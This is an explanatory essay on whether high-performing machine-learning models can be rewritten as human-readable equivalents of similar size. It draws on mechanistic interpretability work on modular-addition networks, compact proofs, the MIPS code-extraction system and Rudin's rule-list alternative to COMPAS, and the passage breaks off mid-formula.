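# Can every high-performing AI model be converted into one that humans understand, at similar performance and size?

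## What converting a model into a readable one would mean

A machine-learning model is a program produced by training rather than written line by line. Engineers choose an architecture and a training procedure, and the procedure adjusts millions or billions of numbers (the parameters, or weights) until the model's outputs fit the training examples. Barez, Wu and colleagues write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) that people specify how these models learn but not what they learn. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what a model has learned by studying its trained weights.

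Chris Olah's team at OpenAI found, for example, that many image-classifying networks have one part that responds to dogs facing left, a separate part that responds to dogs facing right, and a later part that responds when either of them does. Evan Hubinger (2019) mentions this in a footnote to *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*. A programmer who wanted to recognise dogs whichever way they face might instead mirror the picture, or look for features that mirroring doesn't change.

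The method can be written in one line: dog = (dog facing left) OR (dog facing right). People can read that line because they already have words for everything in it. A model could equally rely on distinctions that nobody has a word for, and it is less clear that a readable line exists for such a model. The question is whether every model that performs well has a readable version, and whether that version can be about as good and about as long as the original.

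### The claim and its quantifiers

Call the trained network or program that someone wants to reproduce the *original model*, M, and a proposed equivalent that people can understand a *readable model*, R. The claim is then:

For every M in a class 𝓜 there is a readable R such that d(M, R) ≤ ε and size(R) ≤ k · size(M).

Here d measures how much the two models' behaviour differs, ε is the tolerance, and k is the allowed growth in size. Size means the length of the full description, measured in parameters for a network and in lines of code for a program. Comparing the two requires converting both to a common unit such as bits.

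The order matters. Someone has to fix ε and k first, and they must then serve the whole class. If each model could have its own k, a lookup table with the right output beside every possible input would do for R, and the claim would be true and useless. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, point out that such a table grows exponentially with the number of input features. A black-and-white image of 10 by 10 pixels already has 2^100 versions, about 10^30. (They put this above the number of atoms in the observable universe, which is off by some fifty orders of magnitude, but a 17 by 17 image would get there.)

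Most of the terms allow a strict and a loose reading:

| To settle | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|
| What R must match | M's internal steps | M's outputs, or only its score |
| On which inputs | Every possible input | Inputs typical of the task |
| How large R may be | About as large as M | Polynomially larger |
| How people understand R | As a whole | Part by part |
| Who understands it | One expert, unaided | A team with software tools |

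"Polynomially larger" means R's size grows no faster than some fixed power of M's. Theorists consider such growth modest, and this limit rules out the lookup table. But if M has a billion parameters, even the square of that is 10^18, which is not a similar size.

### Faithful to what?

Similar performance is a weaker requirement than similar behaviour. The *performance gap* is the difference between the two models' scores on the same task. If two classifiers are each right 90 percent of the time, the gap is zero, but they may still give different answers on as many as 20 percent of inputs.

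A readable model is *faithful* if it matches the original to a stated tolerance, either in its outputs or, more strongly, in its *mechanism*, the sequence of internal steps from input to output. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call the first behavioural and the second explanatory faithfulness. An explanation passes their test for explanatory faithfulness if the intermediate values it predicts at each layer closely match the network's actual activity there. Matching outputs don't guarantee matching mechanisms, since two programs can sort the same list by quite different procedures. This difference may not matter to someone who just wants a replacement for M, but it probably should matter to someone who wants to know what M will do in an untried situation.

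However, the test researchers use for the stronger sense can find a match where none exists. They run the algorithm on one input, replace one of its variables with the value that variable takes on another input, and record the new output. They then make the matching substitution inside the network and check whether its output changes in the same way. This requires a map from patterns of network activity to variables in the algorithm. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, then under fairly weak assumptions any network matches any algorithm. The paper also reports maps that scored 100 percent on language models whose weights were still random, in a task about identifying which person named in a sentence is the indirect object. A random network has no method for that task, so the match must have come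 from the map.

"Same mechanism" therefore means very little unless we restrict the map. Most researchers allow only linear maps, which blocks the trick but assumes that networks store information linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite a fair amount of evidence that networks sometimes don't. For the present question, the natural approach would be to count the map as part of R and add its length to R's size. We would then have to weigh the map's complexity against its accuracy, and Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to do that. They found that the map needed for a perfect match gets simpler as training goes on, so its complexity seems to reflect some of what the network has learned.

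In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) argue that the field has no precise notion of a valid interpretation. They propose to treat two interpretations as equivalent if all their possible implementations are equivalent, which lets them check whether two networks share a method without first writing the method down. This helps with comparing models but does not produce a readable one.

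Barbiero and colleagues define interpretability by comparing two ways of reaching an answer. A person can run the model and translate its output into human terms, or translate the input into human terms and reason to the answer themselves. The model is fully interpretable to that person if the two answers agree on every input, and partly interpretable if they agree on only some. Checking every input by brute force would require the same exponentially large table as before.

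In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), Olah explains that he was once quite invested in restricting the claim to typical inputs but no longer is, because even realistic inputs are too varied. An arbitrary object, for example, can enter any natural photograph from any side. The restriction also leaves open what happens on atypical inputs. *One Way to Think About ML Transparency* is a post about networks trained to resemble small decision trees. In the discussion under it, a reader asked what happens if something goes wrong in one of the 10 to 15 percent of cases where the tree and network disagree, and the post's author had no ready answer.

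### Readable to whom?

Barbiero and colleagues observe that any function is in principle interpretable, given a suitable translation and a suitable human. That doesn't mean every human can understand it. The claim therefore needs a *base vocabulary*, the set of concepts and operations that R's reader already understands. An *alien concept* is a distinction that the model relies on but people have no concept for.

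Networks sometimes rely on features that people don't use but can easily understand once told about them. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) gives the example of a typical sweater texture, which predicts sweaters very well. People don't rely on it, probably because other features are easier to recognise from a distance. Ayonrinde and Jaburi reserve the word "alien" for concepts that no explanation could get across to a human. Whether any model depends on such concepts is an open question.

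If the vocabulary is too small for M, R could come with definitions that extend it. That seems fair, as long as the definitions, examples and exercises count towards R's size. Otherwise, a single new word defined as everything M does would count as a successful conversion.

People understand large software part by part, and nobody expects a single engineer to hold an entire operating system in mind. But someone could understand every part and still not understand their joint effect. No one has a good way to measure either kind of understanding. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), aims to rank explanations by how they trade off accuracy against simplicity, but leaves open how to measure simplicity.

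### Existence and finding

The claim is only that R exists, not that anyone can produce it with a practical amount of resources. One successful conversion would prove the claim for that model, but years of failed attempts would not disprove it.

Commenters on *One Way to Think About ML Transparency* illustrated the difference with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. An algorithm can have a very short description in this sense that nobody can find in the time available. One commenter suggested Kt complexity as a better measure, defined as the minimum of length(p) + log t over all programs p that produce the object in time t. If someone runs all programs in parallel and halves a program's share of the time for each extra bit of length, the search reaches p after roughly 2^length(p) · t steps. Kt is therefore about the logarithm of the number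 of steps a brute-force search needs, provided the searcher can recognise the right answer. An ordinary computer can complete the search if Kt is 40 bits, but at 200 bits nobody will ever find the short description this way, even though it exists.

A more sophisticated search might do better, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi doubt that any single method can find the best explanation for every model, kind of data and purpose, because any search has to start with assumptions about what to look for.

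### Two cheap answers

A model's weights already describe it perfectly. If R equals M, the tolerance is zero and the size is identical, so R fails only the requirement that it be readable. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare the researcher's position to that of a physicist who knows every particle exactly and can move each atom at will, but who may still not understand the system those atoms make up.

This happens with tiny networks too. *Reverse Engineering a Neural Network's Clever Solution to Binary Addition* describes networks that learned to add binary numbers with perfect accuracy. The programmer who trained them had all of their tens of thousands of weights but found it very hard to get any grasp of the method from them, and then removed layers and neurons until there was less to examine.

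A person with pen, paper and unlimited time can execute any program without understanding why it gives its output, so being able to work through a model by hand does not make it readable. A network with a billion parameters needs about a billion multiplications for a single output, which would take over 300 years at ten seconds each.

*One Way to Think About ML Transparency* tries to repair this definition. An algorithm passes its test if someone can study it for a few hours and then carry it out from memory on a blank sheet of paper. Monte Carlo tree search, a game-playing method that samples many continuations and favours the promising ones, passes because a person can learn what to do, though running it by hand may take ages. The weight matrices of an image classifier fail. Commenters objected that a neural network could pass, since a person could memorise the training procedure and, given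 the data, train the network afresh on paper. They also noted that a large decision tree would fail, although many people count trees as interpretable. The author replied that the definition was never meant to be precise. It still seems to aim at the right thing, since the reader has to remember something far shorter than the weights.

### Filan's pseudocode and Olah's reverse compiler

In 2018, the AI alignment researcher Daniel Filan described an early version of the idea, which he called *mechanistic transparency*. He wanted tools that take a trained network and output something like pseudocode for the algorithm it runs, so that developers could read it without running the system. The pseudocode could use high-level primitives such as "sort" or "detect cats". Each primitive would break down into further pseudocode, until each remaining piece of the original network was small enough for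 someone to understand with pen and paper within an hour.

Under Filan's conditions, replacing each primitive with its pseudocode, all the way down, should produce the original network or something so close that the differences don't matter. The tools may alter the network slightly to make it easier to analyse, but then people should presumably deploy the altered network. The primitives must also help people understand the network. Writing a 256-layer image classifier as f2(f1(input)), where f1 is the first half of the layers and f2 is the second, does not make it readable.

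In the table's terms, Filan asks for the strict reading of what R must match and the loose reading of how people understand it. He sets no limit on size, and critics soon objected that the code would be unmanageable or too costly. He also expected that some primitives, especially visual ones, couldn't be fully decomposed. The pseudocode would then at least show where they are in the network and what the rest of the network uses them for.

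Researchers have since included this aim in their descriptions of the field. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) discusses specifying a network's computation completely, potentially in a format as explicit as pseudocode. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) defines the field as studying inner computations and translating them into algorithms humans can understand. This is no longer the field's only aim, and Barez and colleagues list complete mechanistic understanding as one of six research orientations.

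Filan later acknowledged that conversations with Olah had probably influenced him. Hubinger has described Olah's views, while warning that the description was his own interpretation. On that account, interpretability works like a compiler in reverse, turning a network into code that people can read. The code might be huge, as long as the Linux kernel, but it would be faithful to the model, and anyone who put in the effort could understand it.

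The kernel runs to tens of millions of lines. GoogLeNet (also known as InceptionV1), the vision network on which Olah's team did much of its work, has 6.8 million parameters, according to *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023). A translation as long as the kernel would have several lines of code for each of those parameters. For a language model with hundreds of billions of parameters, each line would have to represent thousands of parameters. Because the ratio of lines to parameters varies so much between models, the comparison with the kernel doesn't fix a value of k.

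Olah is optimistic because code describes a program's behaviour without growing exponentially with the input, so reverse engineers can understand programs whose behaviour no one could tabulate. A network's parameters are also a finite description, and Olah treats them as a compiled binary whose variables have lost their names. The central task is then to recover the variables by splitting the network's activity into pieces that people can understand separately.

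The analogy with compiled software has a weakness, which Olah himself describes in a talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*. Ordinary software goes from goals to source code to binary, but a neural network never had source code. We know that a readable version of an ordinary binary exists because somebody wrote it. The claim that every model can be converted into a readable one needs the same guarantee for networks, and we don't have it.

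A reader of Hubinger's post asked in what sense discrete code like the Linux kernel could be faithful to a continuous network. If "faithful" means identical outputs, the project looks hopeless, and if it means capturing what is important, somebody has to define that. A member of Olah's team answered that exact equality is nearly impossible because computer arithmetic involves rounding, and that the working standard was a drop-in replacement with no effect on final accuracy. They added that the code could be numerical, and that people understand numerical algorithms.

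The second half of that answer seems right. The first half is a bigger concession than it appears, because two equally accurate models can disagree on many individual inputs, and the same person said that the team had no interest in mere approximations. The objection does make a tolerance unavoidable. "Faithful" has no meaning without a stated precision and a way of measuring it, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi also point out; at maximal precision, an explanation would include a lot of noise along with the method.

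An early, partial test of such a conversion came in January 2021. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues worked out how InceptionV1 detects curves and built a small network by hand on the same principles. The hand-built neurons approximated the trained ones across a range of curve sizes and orientations. This was a conversion in the sense meant here, though of only one family of neurons in one network.

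### Simple, confused, crisp, alien

Olah also guessed how the difficulty changes as models improve, which Hubinger describes as a curve. Very simple models, such as linear regression, are easy to read. Somewhat stronger models are confusing because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and use muddled substitutes. Even stronger models can express those concepts crisply, so they are easier to read. Olah's evidence for this improvement was that InceptionV1 is easier to interpret than AlexNet, an older and weaker network. Around human-level performance, models start to become harder to read again because their concepts, though still crisp, are increasingly alien.

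This is a conjecture, and later evidence counts against the rising part. Zimmermann and colleagues showed more than 1,900 crowd workers example images that activate a single unit of a network strongly or weakly, then asked which of two new images would activate it more. Across nine vision models of up to 89 million parameters, people got about 80 percent right when the examples were natural photographs, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Neither larger models nor larger training sets helped, and the newest architectures did worse than GoogLeNet, the oldest of the nine. The study did not include AlexNet, so it does not contradict Olah's own comparison. It also tested only single units, so it would miss a crisp concept that a network spreads over many of them.

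It is harder to test whether highly capable models rely on concepts alien to people. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) compares six vision models and finds no correlation between capability and human interpretability. Foundation models, which learn from broad data for many uses, were less interpretable than conventionally trained models of the same size. One possible explanation is that they have developed "superhuman" features that work well but make little sense to people. But DINOv3, among the most capable of the six, is also among the most interpretable of the foundation models, which is consistent with a training objective that favours local features. The loss of interpretability therefore seems avoidable, at least for some models.

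Language models designed to be readable from the start show similar results. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), models with a built-in module for human concepts improved on all four of the paper's interpretability measures as computing power grew a thousandfold, though their performance scaled worse by a small and steady amount. However, these models were built with readable parts, and the claim is about converting models that weren't.

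Hubinger suspected that the final drop reflects the limits of an unaided human reader, and that the curve might level off or keep rising if the reader had help from an AI. Ayonrinde and Jaburi have made that hope an explicit conjecture, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. The strong form is that humans can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence within some "explanatory complexity class", given enough time, good explanations and suitable tools. The weak form is that they can understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer no argument for either form, and they leave the complexity class for others to define.

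## A small network for modular addition, rewritten as a formula

Modular addition means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number p. A 12-hour clock uses p = 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small network to do modular addition with p = 113 and then worked out its method. This is probably the best-studied case of a network rewritten as a formula.

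The network is a one-layer transformer, a tiny version of the design behind current language models. An attention layer combines information about the two inputs, a layer of 512 neurons processes the result, and the network then scores each of the 113 possible answers and picks the highest. Based on the dimensions in the paper, it has about 227,000 parameters. The network trained on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible input pairs, and after about 10,000 passes through them it also got nearly all the other pairs right.

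If only the outputs matter, this network had a readable equivalent before anyone trained it, because the expression (a + b) mod 113 always gives the right answer. But nobody gave the network this rule. Nanda and colleagues wanted to know what it did instead, so their formula is meant to be faithful to the network's mechanism.

### Adding by turning

The network represents each number as a point on a circle. At frequency k, the number n sits at the angle 2πkn/p, so counting from 0 up to p winds k times around. The network stores the cosine and sine of this angle, which are the point's coordinates. Adding two numbers then amounts to adding two angles, and the network can do that by multiplying coordinates. Writing w for 2πk/p, the school identities are:

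cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

For each candidate answer c, the network turns back by the angle wc, using one more identity:

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))·sin(wc)

The result is 1 if c is the right answer and less than 1 otherwise. The network does this at several frequencies and adds the results.

Take p = 7, a = 3 and b = 5. Their sum is 8, which leaves a remainder of 1. At frequency 1, the number 3 has coordinates (−0.90, 0.43) and 5 has (−0.22, −0.97). The identities give (0.62, 0.78) for the sum, which is exactly where the number 1 sits. The candidates then score as follows:

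| Candidate c | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Frequency 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| **1** | **1** | **1** | **1** | **3** |
| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |

Frequency 1 alone would be enough to pick the right answer, but the wrong answers 0 and 2 score fairly close to it, at 0.62. With all three frequencies, the right answer scores 3 and every other answer scores −0.5. The wrong answers tie because 1, 2 and 3 are the only distinct frequencies when p is 7.

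When p is 113 there are 56 distinct frequencies, and the trained network relied on five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 would score 0.998, almost as much as the right one. But it scores −0.99 at frequency 35, so adding the two removes the confusion. The complete formula is:

score(c) = Σ αₖ · cos(2πk(a+b−c)/113), for k = 14, 35, 41, 42, 52

Each αₖ is a weight that Nanda and colleagues fitted to the network's scores. The readable model therefore has five frequencies and five weights, compared with about 227,000 parameters in the original. Its reader's base vocabulary must include sines and cosines, which seems fair to assume.

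### How well the formula fits

The network produces about 1.4 million scores, one for each pair and candidate, and the formula accounts for 95 percent of their variance. When Nanda and colleagues used the formula's scores instead of the network's, the loss on unseen pairs fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. The loss is lower when the model is more confident in the right answers, so the readable model performs slightly better. The formula doesn't reproduce the network exactly, because the part it leaves out was slightly raising the loss.

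They also tested the mechanism by intervening inside the network. Any pattern over the pairs is a sum of waves, so they could delete one frequency at a time. Deleting any of the five key frequencies raised the loss considerably, while deleting all the other frequencies lowered it by 70 percent. They also found that the last step, from neurons to scores, depends on just ten directions in the neurons' activity, one cosine and one sine per key frequency. Keeping only those ten halved the loss, and removing them raised it to 5.27, worse than giving all 113 answers equal probability (4.73).

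Most individual neurons also fit this account. For 433 of the 512, a simple polynomial in the sines and cosines of a single frequency explained more than 85 percent of each neuron's variance. Replacing all 433 with their polynomials raised the loss by 3 percent and left accuracy unchanged. Four other networks, trained from different random starting weights, used the same method with three or four key frequencies each.

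This is strong evidence, but the test left the other 79 neurons unchanged. A bigger gap is that the formula describes what the layer of neurons produces but not how. Each neuron applies a function called ReLU, which passes positive inputs through unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. It isn't obvious how hundreds of these add up to the cosine of a sum. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) makes this criticism of Nanda and colleagues and proposes that the neurons perform numerical integration. The layer approximates a smooth trigonometric function by adding up the outputs of many neurons, just as one can estimate the area under a curve by adding up many thin strips.

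The formula also describes only the finished network. During the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network memorised its training pairs. The trigonometric method then developed gradually, while performance on unseen pairs stayed poor. Between passes 9,400 and 14,000, the memorised part disappeared and the loss on unseen pairs fell sharply, a delayed improvement known as grokking. A readable model of the network at pass 1,400 would presumably look more like a list of about 3,800 memorised sums.

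Weight decay, a training rule that keeps shrinking the parameters, pushed the networks towards the short method. Without it or a similar constraint, they never switched to that method. Barez and colleagues summarise a later explanation, in which the memorising and general solutions compete and weight decay matters because they differ in efficiency. So whether a short formula exists here depends on the training as well as the task.

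### A second mechanism, and a common description

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) showed that a slightly different network can add in a different way. The paper used p = 59 and compared a normal transformer with one whose attention is constant, so that it always mixes its two inputs equally. Both networks arranged the numbers in circles. The normal one used the method described above, which the paper calls the Clock. But the Clock has to multiply coordinates, which a network with constant attention can't easily do.

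The constant-attention network instead takes the midpoint between the two numbers' points. The midpoint lies inside the circle, on a line through the centre that depends only on the sum a + b. The network then has to work out which line it is on. Zhong and colleagues call this the Pizza, because the regions around the lines look like slices. At each frequency the score is:

|cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))

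The first factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, and the second is the Clock's score. For 3 + 5 with p = 7, the distances at the three frequencies are 0.62, 0.22 and 0.90. The right answer scores 1.75 in total, and the highest-scoring wrong answer scores 0.22. The Pizza reaches the same answer as the Clock, but by a smaller margin.

The Pizza has a weakness that the Clock doesn't. On a clock face, 1 is opposite 7 and 2 is opposite 8, so both pairs have the centre as their midpoint. The network can't use the midpoint to tell the pairs apart, although one sum is 8 and the other is 10. It compensates by using several circles, on which different pairs are opposite. The constant-attention network got 32.8 percent of sums right with one circle and 91.4 percent with three. The normal transformer got 100 percent with three.

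When the circles were isolated one at a time, the Pizza formula explained over 99 percent of the variance in the constant-attention network's scores, while the Clock formula explained about 75 percent. Someone who tried only the Clock formula would have had a readable model that gave the right answers and fit the scores moderately well, but it would have had the wrong mechanism and would not have shown which sums are hard for the network.

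Small changes in a network's width or attention were enough to switch it from one method to the other. Some networks ran several imperfect Pizzas in parallel. A few used neither method and arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves. *Modular addition without black-boxes* also objects that Zhong and colleagues went through all the inputs to describe what the neuron layer of a constant-attention network computes. Like a lookup table, a description obtained that way is no shorter than the thing it describes.

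*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that these mechanisms are versions of one algorithm, based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem. If a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder narrows the candidates to an evenly spaced set (a coset), and only one number is in both sets.

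This doesn't work directly for p = 113, which is prime and has no smaller factors to divide by. But a neuron tuned to one frequency responds to numbers that lie close together on that frequency's circle, a group that McCracken and colleagues call an approximate coset. Each frequency gives imprecise information about the answer, and adding the scores combines this information. The Clock and the Pizza are two ways to compute it. The paper reports this pattern in transformers and in simpler networks without attention, with one to four layers and with both prime and composite p. Its proofs assume that each neuron follows a wave of a single frequency, an assumption the paper supports with measurements.

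They also prove that the number of frequencies needed for a clear lead grows only with the logarithm of p. Suppose we want the right answer to lead every other by at least a tenth of the maximum score. By their theorem, four random frequencies give at least an even chance of this when p is 113, and twelve are enough when p is a million. The network's table of input vectors, meanwhile, has a row for every number and grows in proportion to p. So at least for this task, the readable model gets relatively smaller as the original grows. (Networks with one hidden layer and no trainable input table are an exception and learn every frequency.)

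The unified description applies to more networks because it leaves out how each one computes its clues. As a result, we can't use it to predict whether a particular network will do poorly on opposite pairs. For that, we still need to know whether the network uses a Clock or a Pizza.

Later work mostly supports this account. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) reports that the circular arrangement appears consistently across studies of modular addition. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) finds the same trigonometric identities in a network that generates images of the answers. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) offers an explanation of why each neuron settles on a single frequency during training. In this explanation, the random starting weights determine which frequency that is.

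Modular multiplication is a more interesting test, because readers can miss a network's structure simply by using the wrong labels for the numbers. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) extends the analysis to this task and describes an earlier study in which the networks seemed to use all frequencies, with no clear pattern. However, other researchers had found discrete logarithms in the weights of networks that multiply. If p is 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3 (after taking remainders), and its discrete logarithm is the exponent. For example, 3 is 3¹ and 5 is 3⁵. Multiplying them adds the exponents to give 3⁶, which leaves a remainder of 1, as does 3 × 5 = 15. Relabeling the numbers by their exponents turns multiplication into modular addition, for which we already have a readable method.

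### Testing an explanation by proof

Ablations show that an explanation fits well on average. A stricter test is whether it helps prove something about the network. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) presents programs that examine a network's weights and return an accuracy the network is guaranteed to reach. The guarantee has to hold even if the explanation is wrong, so the program assumes the worst about everything the explanation doesn't cover. Running the network on every input would give its exact accuracy, but a good explanation should make most of that work unnecessary.

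They tried this on a task other than modular addition, in which the network takes four numbers from 0 to 63 and has to return the largest. There are about 17 million possible inputs, few enough to check them all for comparison. The 151 networks they trained were right 99.92 percent of the time on average. The network puts about 3.4 times as much attention on a number as on the next smaller one, then copies the number it attends to most.

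| Proof | What it takes from the explanation | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Nothing | 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Cubic | The network splits into three separate paths | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | The whole mechanism | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without one algebraic trick | The whole mechanism | 2²¹ (2 million) | 34.9% |

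Using a little understanding of the network makes the proof about four million times shorter and weakens its guarantee by less than five percentage points. Making the proof another sixteen times shorter weakens the guarantee by 25 points. More understanding allowed shorter proofs, but the shortest ones gave weaker guarantees because the explanation doesn't match the network perfectly. Some proofs, for example, assume that attention depends only on the size of the number attended to. Among proofs of the same length, those for networks that fit this assumption better tended to give stronger guarantees.

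The main obstacle is noise. The attention calculation multiplies four weight matrices, each of which consists of a simple pattern plus a small remainder with no visible structure. The remainders hardly affect the product, where the main pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next one. But a proof that simplifies each matrix separately has to allow for the four remainders reinforcing each other in the worst possible way, which makes the error estimate orders of magnitude too large and the guarantee worthless. Multiplying out the matrices would solve the problem, but the proof was meant to avoid that computation.

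Gross and colleagues speculate that there is often no short, human-readable reason why such errors don't build up. If they are right, a readable model could match its original on almost every input without any short proof that it does. We would then have to rely on testing a sample of inputs.

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) used the same kind of proof to settle a disagreement. Modular addition is an example of a group, which is roughly a set with an operation that combines any two elements and can always be undone. Another is the 120 ways of reordering five objects, where combining two reorderings means doing one after the other. Earlier researchers had explained networks trained on this second group in two different ways. Some said the network represents each reordering as a matrix and multiplies the matrices,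 and others said its neurons sort the reorderings into cosets.

According to Wu and colleagues, both had noticed something true about individual neurons but couldn't explain how the neurons jointly produce the answer. Wu and colleagues start from a small set of vectors that each reordering only rearranges. In the main example, these are five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. An idealised network built from such vectors treats all inputs alike, so checking one of the 14,400 input pairs checks them all. Their account also explains why networks learn one representation more often than another of the same dimension, since the more common one needs at least 25 neurons and the rarer one at least 100.

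They trained 100 networks on the task and tried to prove how accurate each was. With the coset explanation, they could never guarantee an accuracy above 0 percent. With the new explanation, they could guarantee at least 95 percent for 45 of the networks, in about a third of the time that brute force took. For roughly half the networks, they could not guarantee anything with the new explanation either. When they inspected these networks, they found that many differed from the explanation in specific ways, such as lacking some of the required neurons.

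All 100 networks had the same design and task, and brute force confirmed that they were almost perfectly accurate. They also had the properties that earlier researchers had pointed to. But Wu and colleagues claim to understand only about half of them, which matters for any claim about every model.

Wu and colleagues also question how much ablations can tell us. They repeated the interventions that other researchers had used to support the coset explanation, but on a network where that explanation cannot be right, and the results still seemed to support it. This doesn't refute the formula from Nanda and colleagues, who used different and more detailed tests, but it is a reason to want proofs as well. When a proof guarantees only 0 percent, though, the explanation may be wrong, or the proof may just have been too pessimistic about what the explanation left out. *Evaluating Explanations* notes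 that the proof method can assess any mechanistic explanation, however researchers arrived at it.

### Converting networks automatically

All of these analyses took experts a lot of manual work. In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) tried to automate the whole conversion with MIPS, a system that takes a trained network and writes a Python program. They tested it on 62 small tasks, such as adding binary numbers or keeping a running total. For each task, they trained a recurrent network, which reads a list one item at a time and stores its memory in a hidden state.

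MIPS first searches for the smallest network that performs the task perfectly, then simplifies its weights without changing what it computes. If the hidden states fall into a few tight clusters or onto a regular grid, MIPS replaces them with bits or whole numbers. The network is now a lookup table that gives the next state for each state and input. Finally, MIPS searches for the shortest formula that reproduces the table.

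In the network for binary addition, the hidden states form four clusters, one for each combination of the current output digit and the carry. The program MIPS produced uses the method taught in school. It adds the two digits and the carry, writes down the last digit of the total, and carries a 1 if the total is more than 1. Michaud and colleagues formally verified that the program adds any two binary numbers correctly, including ones longer than those in the tests.

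Converting a network into Python code does not by itself make it readable. Without the simplification step, the program for adding up the last five numbers uses five variables with starting values such as 198 and 483 and updates them with constants like 472. It is correct, but hardly anyone could tell what it does. The simplified program just stores the last five numbers and adds them.

MIPS solved 32 of the 62 tasks. It did well on sums, differences and copies of recent numbers, on bitwise logic, and on three of the four simulations of simple physics. The failures included:

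- addition of numbers written in bases 3 to 7
- the running minimum and maximum, and the most frequent number so far
- division of binary numbers by 3, 5 and 7
- checks for palindromes, balanced parentheses, even numbers and perfect squares
- running totals modulo 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8, although it managed modulo 3.

Michaud and colleagues identify two main causes of failure. In some networks the hidden states are nearly discrete but too noisy or distorted, so a few entries in the lookup table come out wrong and no simple formula fits them all. The researchers say a person could still spot the formula by looking at the table. Other networks, including those that track the most frequent number, store information as continuous quantities, which MIPS isn't designed to read.

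We learn more from these results about finding readable models than about whether they exist. Michaud and colleagues wrote all the tasks themselves and dropped any that their networks couldn't learn perfectly, so a short program with the same outputs as the network was already known for each of the 30 tasks MIPS failed. GPT-4 Turbo, a leading language model at the time, solved 11 of those 30 from examples of inputs and outputs alone. Its programs match the networks' outputs but may not compute them the same way. MIPS could also choose the smallest network that worked and convert that one, an advantage that someone given a finished model wouldn't have.

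## Decision trees and short rule lists in place of black-box classifiers

In most practical uses of machine learning, such as predicting who will repay a loan, nobody knows a correct rule in advance, unlike in the tasks that Michaud and colleagues wrote. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that simple and accurate models often exist for such problems too. She calls it a myth that interpretable models are necessarily less accurate.

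Her argument mainly concerns structured data, meaning tables whose columns people already understand, such as age or income. On such data, she sees little difference in performance between deep networks and much simpler models. When she and her collaborators predicted failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms they tried differed in performance by at most 1 percent on a fixed data set. Because they could read their models, they also found mistakes in the data and in their own assumptions, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly.

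Rudin and Carlson (2019), in *The Secrets of Machine Learning*, write that one can "pretty much always" find an accurate and interpretable model, even for deep neural networks. This is close to claiming that every high-performing model can be converted into one that humans understand, but it sets no limit on the new model's size.

However, Rudin wants people to train a readable model on the data from the start rather than convert an existing model. She argues that an explanation that matched a black box perfectly would make the black box unnecessary, while one that matches it 90 percent of the time is wrong in one case out of ten. Her readable models therefore have to score as well as the black box, but they don't have to give the same answers or use the same mechanism. This is the loosest reading of the claim, so evidence for it doesn't automatically support the stricter ones.

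### Three rules instead of 130 factors

Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. It estimates how likely someone is to be arrested again after release. The calculation needs more than 130 factors, and the formula is a trade secret. An algorithm called CORELS produced a much shorter model from data on Broward County, Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years if the person meets any of these conditions:

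- he is a man aged 18 to 20
- the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences
- the person has more than three prior offences.

For everyone else, the list predicts no arrest. On the Broward County data, its rates of true and false positives and negatives are similar to those of COMPAS.

CORELS looks for the list with the lowest value of:

(share of training cases the list gets wrong) + λ · (number of rules)

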